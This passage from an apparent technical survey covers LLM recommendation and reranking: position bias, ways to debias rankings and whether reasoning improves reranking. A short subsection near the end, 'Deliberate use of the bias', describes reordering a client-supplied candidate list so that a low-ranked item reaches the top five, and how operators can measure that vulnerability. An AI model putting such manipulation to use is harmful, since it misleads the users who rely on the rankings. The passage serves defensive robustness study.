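The choice of candidates can matter as much as the choice of ranker. In the film conversations that Kapetanovic and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.6 scored an nDCG@10 of 15.0 and EASE scored 9.4 on the same 250 candidates. All the open-weight language models scored below EASE. The candidates came from a search for films with similar descriptions, which found only 29% of the right ones. Claude's score rose to 22.8 when EASE supplied the candidates, and to 29.3 when Claude could name any film without a list, so the original candidates had limited its score more than its ability to recommend had.

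The comparison also favoured the language models because they had the conversation as input, while EASE had only the list of films that the person had said they liked. Claude could use a remark such as wanting something lighter than last time, which EASE would not receive. The result is therefore good evidence about which system works better for such requests, but it does not show that Claude would make better use of the same information.

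Training a language model on recommendations can matter more than its size. R2Rank, with 3 billion parameters, put the right item first more often than DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, on all four of Zheng and colleagues' datasets. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a similar result for requests posted on Reddit. Without training for the task, GPT-5.6 performed about as well as a 2-billion-parameter model trained to recommend and worse than the 4-billion and 9-billion versions, even though GPT-5.6 may have seen the Reddit discussions in training.

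## Position bias: how the order of candidates changes the ranking

The order of candidates in a prompt can change how a language model ranks them, even if that order carries no information. Researchers call this position bias. Conventional recommenders don't have this bias, because they score each item the same way wherever it appears in the list. When researchers shuffled a user's history, GPT-3.5's rankings hardly changed, but they were sensitive to the order of the candidates.

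### The first two measurements

Hou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 lists of 20 films or games, each with one correct item. They put that item at position 0, 5, 10, 15 or 19 and left the rest of the test unchanged. The score varied with the position and fell sharply when the correct item was near the end.

*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports an even larger effect in document search. RankGPT normally starts from BM25's ranking of 100 passages. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on TREC 2019 when it started from the same passages in a different order.

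| Starting order | nDCG@1 | nDCG@5 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's ranking | 82.2 | 71.2 | 65.8 |
| BM25's ranking reversed | 36.4 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| Random | 26.4 | 25.3 | 25.2 |

BM25 scores 50.6 without any reranking, so GPT-3.5 made good use of a good starting order but could not recover from a bad one.

Hou and colleagues chose the positions themselves, so an item's position was unrelated to its relevance. In the other experiment, BM25 put better passages higher, so a model that simply favours passages near the top of the list will be right more often than not. Some of the 65.8 is therefore due to BM25's ordering.

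### What a consistent ranker would have done

If the model ranked passages according to a single fixed order, RankGPT's sliding window would give the same top ten from any starting order. Each new window holds the ten best passages so far and ten new ones, so none of the ten passages it ranks highest could drop out as the window moves up the list.

A ranker with fixed preferences would produce the same top ten from any starting order, even if those preferences were wrong. The fall from 65.8 to 32.8 must therefore come from inconsistent choices or from how the program handles incomplete answers.

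Small inconsistencies in each window can greatly reduce a good passage's chance of reaching the top ten. A passage that starts in the bottom ten has to finish in the upper half of all nine windows to get there. If a good passage has an independent 90% chance of doing so in each window, its chance of reaching the top ten is $0.9^9$, or 39%. With BM25's usual order, its ten best passages enter only the last window, so they have to finish in the upper half just once.

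Position bias may make this worse. The ten passages that move up from one window always appear in the second half of the next prompt, below ten new ones. If GPT-3.5 gives too little weight to passages near the end of a list, as it did with films, a good passage that starts near the bottom is at a disadvantage in each window it moves through.

This account does not explain why a random order gave worse results than a reversed one. Relevant passages start about halfway up on average in a random order, so the results should have been better. The test has only 43 queries, so some of the difference may be chance. GPT-3.5 did much better when it had just 20 shuffled passages to order in a single prompt, scoring 75.7 on a small set of new questions, compared with 55.8 for BM25. This fits the idea that most of the damage builds up over successive windows.

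Qin and colleagues attribute the loss to the fallback to the input order. A passage that the model leaves out goes to the end of the window and usually can no longer reach the top ten. For a model such as Flan-UL2, which rarely gave a usable list, the fallback would determine nearly the whole ranking. But GPT-3.5 omitted fewer than 1% of passages and seldom refused to rank. Those counts come from runs that started with BM25's order, and failures may be more common with other orders. Even so, inconsistent choices probably account for most of GPT-3.5's loss.

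GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent when it made a second pass over the list. A consistent ranker would leave its own top ten unchanged, but GPT-3.5's nDCG@1 fell from 82.2 to 78.3, so it had put a different passage first for some queries. Its nDCG@10 rose slightly, to 66.6.

### Comparing a list with its reverse

Moving the correct item requires knowing which item is correct, and it tests only one item per list. In 2025, Bito and colleagues measured the stability of the whole ranking instead. They shuffled a list of candidates, had Llama 3.3 70B rank it, reversed the list, had the model rank it again, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

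When the candidates in the prompt were reversed, the average tau between the original and new rankings was 0.67 for 10 MovieLens films, 0.55 for 20 and 0.47 for 30. This means the reversal changed the order of about one pair in six in lists of 10 and more than one in four in lists of 30. On Amazon books, tau was 0.55 for 10 candidates and 0.47 for 30.

A model that samples its answers may give different rankings for the same prompt, so some of this disagreement could be unrelated to order. Another test in the study used lists of 10 films that alternated between popular and obscure titles. The team did not shuffle these lists between runs, and the rankings agreed with each other at 0.90. Reversing the same lists lowered agreement to 0.63, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement.

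Bito and colleagues also drew candidates from different parts of the popularity range. Agreement after reversal stayed between 0.63 and 0.67 whether the films were popular, obscure or mixed. Position bias is therefore not just a side effect of the model's preference for popular items.

### Preferences that contradict each other

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) looked at what the rankings imply about pairs of items. They tested three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on lists of films and books, shuffling each list 20 times. They read the ranking from the model's output probabilities, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking and only the order of the candidates could change it.

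With 25 candidates, the average tau between shuffles ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. To see whether any single order could summarise the 20 rankings, the team calculated $q(i,j)$, the share of rankings that put item $i$ above item $j$, and looked for the order $\sigma$ that the rankings contradict least:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \min_{\sigma} \sum_{i \text{ above } j \text{ in } \sigma} \big(1 - q(i,j)\big),$$

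where $K$ is the number of candidates. A result of 0 would mean that all the rankings were identical. The models scored between 0.10 and 0.14. Even the best compromise, in other words, conflicted with 10 to 14% of the preferences the model had expressed.

The team also measured how much the preference between two items depends on where they appear in the prompt. They divided the prompt into regions, such as the beginning, middle and end. For each pair, they compared the arrangement most favourable to one item with the least favourable. On average, that item's chance of ranking above the other differed by 39 to 54 percentage points. These figures probably exaggerate the effect. If there are three regions, the 20 shuffles are spread over nine arrangements, about two each, so chance alone can produce a wide gap.

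### Which positions help

No position is best for every model. GPT-3.5 did worst when the correct item came near the end, but in the 2026 study by Bito and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B put items from early in the prompt into its top five less often than later ones.

Training can change the pattern. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, fine-tuned the same Llama model to rank films, then moved one item through all 25 positions in the list while keeping the list otherwise the same. The items they moved showed no sign of being relevant to the user. The model ranked these items highest when they appeared somewhat before the middle of the list, and lower when they appeared first or near the end. The average rank differed by 3.1 places between the best and worst positions.

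Rankers trained for document search also show position bias. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the relevant passage through each of 20 places in the list. Three trained rerankers, RankZephyr, FIRST and ListT5, did worse when the passage came later.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, including Qwen3 versions from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found no sign that sensitivity to order declined steadily with size. None of these 2026 studies tested that year's leading commercial models. The results show that the problem persists in small open models, which companies are most likely to run on thousands of lists a minute.

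### Places and labels

Items in a prompt are usually labelled in order, with "A" or "[1]" for the first, so a model that favours the first item may be responding to its position or to its label. Researchers have separated these two effects most carefully in multiple-choice questions.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on four-option exam questions. They moved the correct answer to the same position in every question and measured how accuracy changed. The table shows results on MMLU.

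| Model | Original places | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

LLaMA-30B trails GPT-3.5 by 14 points on the original questions but overtakes it when the correct answer is always A. LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time even when each letter was correct equally often, so moving every correct answer there raised its score. Falcon was biased against A.

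To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the labels, so that the options might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If the bias came from the options' positions, the differences in accuracy between labels should have disappeared. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four labels only fell from 5.5 points to 5.1. When the team then removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option in full, the standard deviation fell to 1.0, with almost no loss of accuracy. GPT-3.5's bias was therefore mostly token bias, a preference for certain labels.

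This conclusion does not hold for every model. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without labels. In LLaMA-2-70B the bias grew slightly on two of the three tests, which suggests that its preferences for certain positions and certain labels had partly cancelled out. Zheng and colleagues concluded that position bias is real but irregular, and that token bias is the more important cause.

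Their method may also overstate the bias of chat models. For the open models, they took the letter with the highest next-token probability as the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that work on this bias had examined only the first token, and that the answer a model writes out might be less sensitive to the order of the options. The literature review in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) reports later research finding that the most probable letter often differed from the answer the model went on to write, and that the written answers were much more stable when the options were reordered.

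Some newer models still have preferences of this kind. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models tended to avoid D when researchers swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions. The test could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. The correct answers in the original questions were spread fairly evenly over the four letters, and the ordinary scores were very close to the average over all four placements, which shows that a balanced test limits the effect of these preferences on scores.

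A candidate's position and its label can both bias a ranking. RankGPT numbers its passages, so reversing the list changes both the position and the number of each passage. Shuffling the numbers separately would distinguish the two effects. In 2025, Bito and colleagues found that reversing a list of films changed the ranking even though their prompt gave only titles, without numbers, so labels can't explain that instability. Leaving out labels is impractical when the candidates are long. In the systems for ranking job applicants that Du and Liu study, for example, a model cannot repeat each résumé in full to show which one it means.

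### Where the bias comes from

Most large language models process text from left to right, so their internal representation of each candidate in a list reflects the candidates before it but not those after it. Identical descriptions at different positions therefore have different representations. This means that order can affect the ranking, but it does not determine which positions benefit.

Qiao and colleagues point to two earlier findings about attention that may help explain position bias. With the usual way of encoding positions, attention tends to weaken with distance, so a model may focus less on passages far from the query. Models also attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens are unimportant. If the query comes at the end of the prompt, the two effects together would favour passages at the beginning and end over those in the middle.

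Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that pattern in 2023 in *Lost in the Middle*. As Qiao and colleagues summarise it, models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long text. Researchers often cite this finding to explain position bias in rankings, but the curves above match it only loosely. GPT-3.5 was weak at the end of the list, and the fine-tuned Llama model ranked items highest when they were just before the middle.

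A model trained to rank can learn from its training data that early passages are better, because the examples usually come from a search engine, which tends to put relevant passages near the top. Qiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same rankings arranged in different ways. They tested it with passages in the order given by Contriever, a retrieval model, and then in shuffled order. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over ten test sets.

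| Arrangement of the training lists | Tested in Contriever's order | Tested on shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine's order only | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random shuffles added | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Each passage shown in widely spread places | 51.9 | 51.9 |

When the test lists were shuffled, the model trained only on the search engine's order lost 10 points, while the model that had seen each passage in many positions lost none. This is good evidence that training data can create most of the position bias in a trained ranker, but it does not explain why models never trained to rank have it too.

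The bias also seems to be stronger when the model has less information to base its choice on. Zhang and colleagues found that order had more influence on rankings of Amazon books and clothing than of films, whose descriptions contain more structured information, though they stress that this is only an association. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues corrected for label bias on exam questions, the answers that changed were usually ones the model had been unsure about, where even a weak preference for a position can tip the decision.

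### Asking the model to ignore the order

The simplest remedy, changing the prompt, does not seem to work. Zhang and colleagues tried five prompts on their fine-tuned Llama model. They told the model in one prompt that the order was random and meaningless, in another to act as a ranker that never depends on order, and in a third to assess each item before comparing them. The gap between the best and worst positions stayed between 2.9 and 3.2 places, compared with 3.1 for the original prompt.

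Zheng and colleagues found something similar when GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions. Telling the model that the options were shuffled and that it should consider them fairly made the bias on MMLU slightly worse. Letting it think step by step reduced the bias only a little.

### Shuffling and merging

Another approach is to average out the bias across several rankings. The model ranks several shuffled versions of the list, and a program merges the results. Hou and colleagues called this bootstrapping. They used three shuffles, and it improved their rankings on both films and games.

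A common way to merge rankings is the Borda count, which gives each item points for its place in every list. For example, three rankings of the same items might be ABC, ACB and BAC. If first place earns 2 points, second earns 1 and third earns 0, A gets 5 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so the merged ranking is ABC.

Bito and colleagues (2025) compared this method, using three shuffles for each merged ranking, with a single prompt and with their own method, which asks for one item at a time. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement is the average Kendall's tau.

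| Candidates | Method | Agreement after reversal | Agreement between shuffled runs | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 films | Single prompt | 0.67 | 0.71 | 66 |
| | Merged | 0.66 | 0.79 | 67 |
| | One at a time | 0.75 | 0.77 | 71 |
| 30 films | Single prompt | 0.47 | 0.51 | 40 |
| | Merged | 0.48 | 0.68 | 42 |
| | One at a time | 0.69 | 0.78 | 45 |
| 10 books | Single prompt | 0.55 | 0.63 | 75 |
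| | Merged | 0.56 | 0.72 | 76 |
| | One at a time | 0.65 | 0.74 | 68 |
| 30 books | Single prompt | 0.47 | 0.49 | 52 |
| | Merged | 0.47 | 0.63 | 51 |
| | One at a time | 0.65 | 0.70 | 42 |

Merging made shuffled runs agree much more, but the reversal score barely moved. This is odd because averaging over several orders should improve both. The team may have calculated the reversal score from the separate rankings before merging them, which would explain why it is almost the same as for a single prompt. Merging also left accuracy nearly unchanged, so users mainly gain a more stable list for three times the computation.

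Raphael Tang and colleagues described a related method, permutation self-consistency, in a 2023 paper. It searches for a central ranking rather than adding up points. The central ranking has the fewest pairwise disagreements with all the shuffled results, and is the same compromise order $\sigma$ as in the formula for contradictory preferences above. Finding it exactly would require searching every possible order, so programs usually approximate it for long lists.

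Qiao and colleagues applied this method to FIRST, one of the trained rerankers, with up to 20 shuffles. Its performance peaked after six shuffles on TREC 2019 and eight on TREC 2020, so the full benefit required six to eight times as much computation. The shuffled runs can be done in parallel, so the user need not wait longer.

### Asking in both orders

Pairwise ranking allows a more complete check for position bias because two passages have only two possible orders. Qin and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and treated conflicting answers as a tie. Reversing the order also swaps the labels A and B, so this method cancels a preference for either label or position, but it doubles the number of calls. A listwise ranker can only sample the possible orders, since a list of 20 candidates has more than two quintillion.

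To test the method, Qin and colleagues reversed BM25's list. The table gives nDCG@10 on TREC 2019, with RankGPT for comparison.

| Method | Starting from BM25's order | Starting from the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Flan-UL2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Ten sliding passes, Flan-UL2 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| One sliding pass, Flan-UL2 | 57.6 | 26.0 |
| RankGPT, GPT-3.5 | 65.8 | 32.8 |

Comparing all pairs made the starting order almost irrelevant, but it takes thousands of calls per query.

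The sliding method takes less compute but gives less protection against changes in the initial order. The collapse after one pass comes from the method rather than the model, because a single pass settles only first place, and most of the other passages at the top of the reversed list are BM25's worst. With ten passes, a consistent judge would reach the same top ten from any order. Flan-UL2 still lost 8 points, probably in part because a tie leaves both passages where they are. This usually keeps the better passage on top in BM25's order but stops a good passage from moving up in the reversed order. Qin and colleagues call the ten-pass version "quite robust", which is fair in comparison with RankGPT but generous given an 8-point loss.

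### Choosing one item at a time

Bito and colleagues' 2025 method also simplifies the question. The model picks one item from the list and the program removes it, repeating until the list is empty. This method's rankings changed least when the list was reversed, as the table in the section on merging shows. Agreement fell only slightly as the lists grew, from 0.75 with 10 films to 0.69 with 30.

It also improved accuracy on films, but on books nDCG@5 fell from 75 to 68 with 10 candidates and from 52 to 42 with 30, even though the model's rankings were evidently quite consistent. The study does not explain why the results for films and books differed.

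Picking one item at a time is also slow. Ranking 30 items takes 30 calls, or 29 if the program places the last item itself, and each call has to wait for the one before. Picking several items per call would be quicker, but it brings the bias back. With 20 films, agreement after reversal was 0.72 when the model picked one item at a time, 0.68 with three and 0.61 with five.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

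If a model has a fixed preference for certain labels, it should be possible to measure that preference once and correct for it. Zheng and colleagues developed a method for this called PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives to label $d$, when option $o$ carries that label, is the product of two separate parts:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d) \times P_{\text{content}}(o).$$

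The prior measures how much the model favors a label regardless of the option attached to it, and the content term measures how much it favors the option itself. To separate them, the program rotates a question's $n$ options through the labels so that each option carries each label once, then averages the logarithm of the observed probability for each label. Because every label has been paired with every option, the content terms add up to the same total for each label, so any difference between the labels' averages comes from the prior.

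For new questions, the program divides each option's observed probability by its prior. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, but its prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Dividing gives 0.86 for A and 1.33 for B. The corrected answer is therefore B, because the model gave A a lower probability than its prior and B a higher one.

The method needs no correct answers, and a small sample of questions is enough to estimate the prior. With four options and a 5% sample, total computation rises by about 15%. The prior also carried over reasonably well between subjects, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The method mainly requires access to the model's probabilities. These were not available for GPT-3.5, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers to a question.

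Rankings are harder to correct because a list of 25 items has far more positions and possible outcomes. In a 2026 study, Bito and colleagues adapted a calibration method called STELLA, which first measures how the position of the right item affects the model's top choice. This stage used up to 150 sample lists. Each list was tested with the right item in each of the 25 positions and five shuffles per position, for a total of up to 18,750 runs. For each new list, the method then queries the model up to ten times and updates its estimate of which item is best.

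The table compares the methods for Llama-3.2-3B with 25 candidates. The one-at-a-time method here also reshuffles the remaining items after every choice. The hit rate is the percentage of lists with a relevant item in the top five.

| Method | Runs per list | Agreement, films | Agreement, books | Hit rate, films | Hit rate, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 55.6 | 21.5 |
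| Three shuffles merged | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 54.8 | 23.0 |
| One at a time | 25 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 56.3 | 21.2 |
| Calibration | up to 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 59.2 | 23.5 |

Calibration had the highest hit rate for all three models in the study, but its rankings from different shuffles were almost unrelated. It also gave every position in the prompt a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five. A method can treat all positions equally and still produce inconsistent rankings, as random ordering would. STELLA's rankings are probably unstable because the method learns only from the model's first choice in each run, which provides little information about how to order the other 24 items.

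### Correcting the bias in training

Developers who can fine-tune a model have other options. The easiest is to vary the order of the training lists, which removed the average loss from shuffling in Qiao and colleagues' experiment. They also measured how often an existing reranker moved a passage from input place $i$ to output place $r$, and gave more weight during training to rare moves, such as from last place to first. Once the training lists were balanced, the weighting raised the average score only slightly, from 51.9 to 52.4 in Contriever's order and from 51.9 to 52.0 on shuffled lists.

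Training took about seven hours on four graphics processors, and ranking afterwards takes no more computation than before. All 20 single runs of the debiased model on TREC 2019, and 17 of 20 on TREC 2020, also did better than FIRST with merged shuffles. However, the debiased model benefits less from a good starting order, and it did worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage was in one of the first three places. It might therefore be better to keep some of the bias in a search engine whose first stage is very reliable.

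Zhang and colleagues got a different result from shuffling. In their experiment on films, adding shuffled lists to the training data left the model about as sensitive to order as before. They removed most of the bias by having the model score the same list in two orders and penalizing any difference between the two sets of scores during training, but this lowered the quality of the rankings.

### Scoring items separately and building models that cannot see the order

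A pointwise ranker reads one candidate at a time, so the order of candidates can't influence it. R2Rank, the small recommender from the previous section, works this way. Zheng and colleagues (not the team that studied multiple-choice questions) designed it this way partly to avoid position bias. The model writes out its reasoning about a single item, and a small additional network turns that reasoning into a score.

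Scoring candidates separately takes one run per candidate and gives up direct comparison. It also leaves errors that don't depend on order. In Zhang and colleagues' test on films, the pointwise ranker still put an item with no sign of relevance in its top five 16% of the time, because it had misjudged the item.

An order-invariant model processes the whole list but receives no information about which item came first. Zhang and colleagues tested InvariRank, a design that gives every candidate the same position numbers and changes the attention pattern so that a candidate's place in the list doesn't affect which text it can attend to. Du and Liu use a similar idea to rank résumés. The table shows nDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 1, for rankers that Zhang and colleagues built on Llama-3.2-3B.

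| Ranker | Films | Books | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listwise | 0.829 | 0.618 | 0.449 |
| Penalty for inconsistency | 0.777 | 0.552 | 0.424 |
| Order-invariant | 0.784 | 0.510 | 0.424 |
| Pointwise | 0.763 | – | – |

On films, the order-invariant ranker produced almost the same ranking however the candidates were shuffled, with a tau of 0.99 between shuffles compared with 0.85 for the ordinary ranker. The two rankers had the same training data and scoring method, so the difference also confirms that the bias comes from the attention pattern and position numbers. On books, however, making the ranker order-invariant lowered ranking quality by more than a sixth.

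That loss may not be inevitable. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small T5 model whose encoder reads the list in both directions. It scored 0.876 on films, better than any of the Llama rankers, and the gap between its best and worst positions was 0.7 places instead of 3.1. A ranker can therefore be both more accurate and less sensitive to order than the ordinary Llama model. Reading in both directions may not be the reason, because the T5 model also differs from the Llama rankers in size, training and scoring method.

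### Deliberate use of the bias

If the order of candidates affects the ranking, anyone who controls the order can influence the result. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is a practical risk for services that accept a list from a client and return it ranked. Reordering the list can move an item that would normally rank low into the top five without any change to its description. It had almost no effect on order-invariant and pointwise rankers.

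Operators can check how vulnerable a ranker is to manipulation by shuffling the candidates and measuring how much the ranking changes. Across 24 combinations of models and datasets, the rankers whose results changed most under shuffling were also the easiest to manipulate, with a correlation of −0.97 between stability and vulnerability. Differences between the datasets explain part of this, but the correlation was still −0.78 after Zhang and colleagues allowed for them.

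## Whether reasoning before ranking improves the result

The rankers described so far mostly answered at once, and RankGPT instructed the model not to explain its order. Because written reasoning had helped so much with maths problems, several groups in 2025 had models reason about the candidates before ranking them. In fair comparisons on document search, a model trained to reason first has usually ranked worse than the same model trained to answer directly. A test in recommendation suggests that reasoning first helps, but its baseline may have been too weak.

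### Queries that need inference

Reasoning should help most when the wording of a document does not show that it is relevant. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of such cases, with 1,384 queries in 12 sets. Seven sets take their questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. In these sets, a passage counts as relevant if a well-regarded answer links to its page and all the annotators agree that it helps with the question. The other five contain coding and maths problems, for which a relevant document might be a solved problem that uses the same theorem, or the manual page for a command the solution needs.

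One of the best retrieval models of 2024 scored 59.0 on ordinary search tests but 18.3 on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the relevant documents requires reasoning. Using a language model's reasoning about the question as the search query raised scores by up to 12.2 points.

Even short queries can require inference. In one example, the query was whether snow leopards change colour, and a passage said that their base colour "varies" from smoky grey to yellowish tan. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that this could mean individual leopards differ in colour and judged the passage not relevant, whereas a ranker that only matched topics might have put it first.

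In many searches, the model can tell whether a passage is relevant just by reading it, so reasoning adds little. Reasoning may also make the ranking worse, because it usually ends in a judgment that the passage is or isn't relevant, while a ranker also has to decide which of two relevant passages is better.

### How a reasoning reranker is built

The snow leopard example comes from the training data of Rank1, a pointwise reranker. To build it, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 judge about 635,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO. They removed the less reliable judgements and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the remaining 386,000 to imitate both R1's reasoning and its verdicts.

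To rank passage $d_i$ for a query $q$, Rank1 first writes its reasoning $z_i$ and then answers "true" or "false". The score is the probability of "true" relative to "false" at that point:

$$s_i = \frac{p(\text{true} \mid q, d_i, z_i)}{p(\text{true} \mid q, d_i, z_i) + p(\text{false} \mid q, d_i, z_i)}.$$

A listwise version reads many passages, writes one text comparing them, and then gives the order.

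Imitation rewards a model for writing like R1, whether or not the ranking is good. Reinforcement learning can reward the ranking itself. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, used the reward

$$R = \text{nDCG@10} + \phi \cdot \text{Recall@10} + \gamma \cdot \text{RBO}$$

for their listwise rerankers. Recall@10 is the share of relevant passages in the top ten, RBO measures overlap with a reference ranking, and $\phi$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Answers in the wrong format earn 0 or −1.

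Rewarding a pointwise model this way is harder, because sorting is abrupt. A small change in a score does nothing until two items swap places. R2Rank, the small recommender from the earlier sections, gets around this by drawing a ranking $\tau$ at random during training, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

$$P(\tau \mid s) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}.$$

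With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for items A, B and C, A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then ranks above C with probability 0.73, so the order A, B, C has a probability of about 0.49. Because these probabilities change smoothly with the scores, the nDCG of the sampled ranking can guide both the scores and the reasoning behind them.

All of these models were trained to rank, so none is strictly zero-shot. Rank1's results on BRIGHT are zero-shot only in the looser sense that Hou and colleagues used, because it was not trained on BRIGHT's own data.

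### Rank1's results

On BRIGHT, the list the rerankers started from scored 26.5. The 7-billion-parameter Rank1 raised the score slightly to 27.5, while monoT5 lowered it to 16.8 and RankLLaMA, another supervised reranker of about the same size as Rank1, lowered it to 13.9. Rank1's lead over the other two therefore comes mostly from how much they worsened the list, rather than from a large gain due to reasoning.

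The starting list was so good because BM25 had searched with GPT-4o's reasoning about each question. BM25 scored 14.8 with the questions alone, so most of the improvement came from reasoning about the question before any reranking.

Rank1 did worse on ordinary search. Its three model sizes averaged between 40.9 and 41.7 on nine BEIR sets, above BM25's 38.5 but below monoT5's 44.7. On TREC 2019, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.1, compared with 76.2 for RankLLaMA. Weller and colleagues found that about a sixth of the passages in Rank1's top ten had no relevance label and so counted as irrelevant. After they labelled these passages and rechecked the models' apparent mistakes, Rank1 scored 78.6 and RankLLaMA 76.9. Old labels probably do penalise newer rankers, but Rank1's own developers supplied the new labels.

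RankLLaMA also has a different base model and different training data, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Rerankers trained alike

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, ran the missing comparison by training two rerankers from the same Qwen2.5 model on Rank1's data, one with the reasoning included and one with it removed. The second reranker learned to answer "true" or "false" immediately. They also tested the first with its reasoning switched off, by replacing the reasoning with a sentence stating that it had finished thinking. The table shows nDCG@10 for the 7-billion-parameter models. The middle column is an average over five TREC tests.

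| Reranker | Ordinary web search | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer directly | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained to reason | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning switched off | 58.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained to reason, average of eight runs | 59.2 | 30.7 |

The direct reranker scored higher than the reasoning reranker even on BRIGHT, and it also scored higher on average with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Switching the reasoning off improved the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on both kinds of test, but it lowered the smallest reasoning model's BRIGHT score from 15.6 to 11.6.

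Lu and colleagues extended the comparison to listwise ranking and reinforcement learning, using Qwen3 models. Only the listwise models in this table were trained with reinforcement learning.

| Reranker | BRIGHT, direct | BRIGHT, reasoning | BEIR, direct | BEIR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 4 billion | 25.5 | 16.5 | 45.4 | 40.1 |
| Pointwise, 8 billion | 26.8 | 20.7 | 43.7 | 39.3 |
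| Listwise, 4 billion | 25.9 | 25.0 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| Listwise, 8 billion | 27.1 | 25.9 | 41.8 | 39.9 |

Reasoning clearly hurt the pointwise rerankers. The listwise gaps are much smaller, and chance differences between training runs could explain some of them. *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same direct pointwise reranker three times, and the standard deviation of its score was 0.7 on BRIGHT and 1.7 on TREC 2019. The listwise results are good evidence that reasoning did not help much, but only weak evidence that it hurt.

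Larger models did not reverse the pointwise result. Chen and colleagues trained rerankers with up to 32 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen3 model scored 24.6 on BRIGHT without reasoning and 23.0 with it. On TREC 2019, the scores were 73.7 and 70.1. They found the same pattern with a Llama model and with reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro, which people usually preferred to reasoning from R1.

### Reasoning without training to rank

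Chen and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained as rerankers, a setup closer to the zero-shot ranking of 2023. They prompted the models to answer "true" or "false", either directly or after giving a short reason.

| Model | BRIGHT, direct | BRIGHT, reasoning | TREC 2019, direct | TREC 2019, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.1 | 15.3 | 61.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.7 | 17.8 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
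| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.3 | 17.7 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8 | 16.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.2 | 18.8 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.4 | 17.2 | 67.7 | 58.5 |

On ordinary search, reasoning made almost no difference except in the largest Qwen3 model, where it lowered the score by 9 points. On BRIGHT, it helped only Qwen2.5-7B. This is nearly the opposite of the result for maths problems, where large models gained the most from writing out their steps. All of these are open models, and the leading commercial models of 2026 might behave differently.

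### Why reasoning blurs the ranking

In one of Jedidi and colleagues' examples, the query is "how to help a jammed finger", and the passage compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions in passing that a splint can treat both. The reasoning reranker wrote that the passage was "somewhat relevant", but it had to choose between two answers and gave "true" a probability of 0.999. A passage with full instructions could hardly score higher. The direct reranker gave the same passage 0.374, so a more relevant passage could score well above it.

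The same thing happened across TREC 2019. The direct reranker gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning reranker gave almost none. Switching off its reasoning raised that share to 21.4%, and made the model worse at separating relevant passages from irrelevant ones but better at ranking them. Jedidi and colleagues concluded that recognising partial relevance matters more for ranking than correctly classifying passages as relevant or irrelevant. Averaging the scores from eight runs also helps, because the runs sometimes disagree and the average then falls in between.

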